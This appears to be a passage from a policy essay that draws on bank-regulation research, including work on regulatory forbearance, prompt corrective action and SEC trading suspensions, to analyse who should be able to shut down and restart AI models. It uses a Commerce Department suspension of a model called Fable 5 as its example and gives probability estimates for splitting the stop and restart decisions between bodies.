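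In *Allocating bank regulatory powers*, Kahn and Santos (2001, journal version 2005) found that a single regulator with all these roles leaves banks with too little monitoring. It may also show too much forbearance, letting weak banks stay open in the hope that they recover. Their main remedy is to let the deposit insurer close banks and insure the emergency loans as well. The insurer then has a strong reason to act early, because it pays for the losses a failing bank runs up while it stays open.

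The main worry about bank regulators is that they close banks too late, unlike the official in the earlier calculation, who stops too early. Closing a bank causes an immediate public row, while the harm from waiting may appear only under the next regulator. Morrison and White (2013), in *Reputational Contagion and Optimal Regulatory Forbearance*, add that one bank's failure can make depositors doubt the regulator's competence and withdraw money from other banks it supervises. In their model, the regulator's best choice may be to quietly keep the weak bank open.

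An AI regulator could face the same pressure if it had tested a model and approved its launch. Stopping the model would suggest that the test had missed something, and might make customers doubt the other models the regulator had approved. The US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards, and the Commerce Department still stopped the model after three days. But nobody in government had formally approved it, so the department had less to retract.

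Legislators can also limit the regulator's choice in advance. *Towards Time-Consistency in Bank Regulation* describes the US rules on "prompt corrective action", which were meant to make it harder for regulators to ignore a bank's decline. Congress passed them in 1991, after regulators had let insolvent savings banks stay open and taxpayers had to cover about $124 billion of the losses. The rules require regulators to take stronger steps as a bank's capital, its cushion against losses, falls below set levels. If the capital is almost gone, regulators must generally close the bank within 90 days.

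The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, found in 2011 that the rules had not prevented widespread losses to the insurance fund, partly because capital tends to fall only after a bank is in trouble. The House draft's list of past incidents has the same weakness.

These ideas apply only partly to AI. Bank capital is an imperfect measure, but there is no agreed measure of how dangerous an AI model is. No AI body has a duty, like the deposit insurer's, to compensate people harmed because a system wasn't switched off. When US officials close a bank, they usually arrange for another bank to take over its deposits within days, so customers keep their money, whereas users of a suspended AI model have to find and test a replacement themselves. These papers are also theoretical models of banks, so they show how incentives could work but don't measure how strong they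 are in an AI regulator.

*Who Should Act as Lender of Last Resort?*, Kahn and Santos's comment on Repullo's model, showed that when regulators' goals differ enough to produce different decisions, they also have a reason to withhold information from each other. A bank supervisor that wanted its banks to keep using an AI model might be slow to tell a central AI authority about a payment error, for fear that the authority would switch the model off. But regulators who read the same file become less independent. To limit this, they could share the raw evidence and still judge it separately.

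When powers are divided among agencies, a company may also be tempted to choose which one decides its case. A bank might borrow more or less to come under the agency it preferred. Whatever OpenAI's reason for creating its Irish subsidiary, doing so later took an Italian privacy case away from the Garante.

### Different bodies for stopping and restarting

Klaassen and Frazier's questions about AI kill switches, such as who would use them and when, all concern switching a system off. Fable 5's users also needed to know who could switch it back on, which was the same department that had ordered it off.

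An official who ordered a shutdown has reasons to prolong it. Lifting the order quickly may look like admitting a mistake. The official can also use the restart to bargain for things that have little to do with the danger. Anthropic's promises about future releases may be an example.

Other areas of law separate the two decisions. American police can arrest someone without a warrant, but a judge must generally confirm within 48 hours that they had good reason. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, can suspend trading in a company's shares without a hearing for up to ten business days. In the 1970s it kept one company's shares off the market for more than a year through a series of short orders. The Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Sloan* (1978) that the commission could not keep renewing a suspension on the same facts. A time limit on AI suspensions would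 need a similar ban on renewal.

A short shutdown suits a decision-maker who acts on weak evidence. If shutting down a safe system for 18 days costs $10 million, three days cost about $1.7 million. If three days are enough to find out whether the danger is real, society should order the short shutdown once *p* exceeds about 2 per cent, rather than 10. The official with little to lose would still act too soon, at about 0.2 per cent, but each mistaken shutdown would last three days instead of 18.

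If any one of the three deciders in the earlier example can order a three-day stop, and two must agree to extend it, they would briefly stop a safe system 14.3 per cent of the time but keep it off for longer only about 0.1 per cent of the time. However, some dangerous systems would be switched back on. If each decider is as likely to be wrong at the second vote as at the first, a dangerous system would end up running about 24 per cent of the time. If testing during the pause cuts each decider's chance of missing a danger from 30 to 10 per cent, that figure falls to about 5 per cent. Separating the decisions is therefore worthwhile only if somebody tests the model during the pause, which requires access to it while it is offline.

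The second body may also know less than the first, because Commerce might withhold intelligence from a judge or a technical panel, or pass on only the evidence that supports its order. Officials may also order stops more freely if they expect somebody else to correct them.

A separate body could be just as cautious about a restart as the first if the public would blame it for whatever the model did afterwards. A shutdown order that lapses unless the body publishes reasons to extend it would counter this, but the developer could then withhold evidence until the order lapsed. The deadline would therefore have to run from the day the developer handed over its records.
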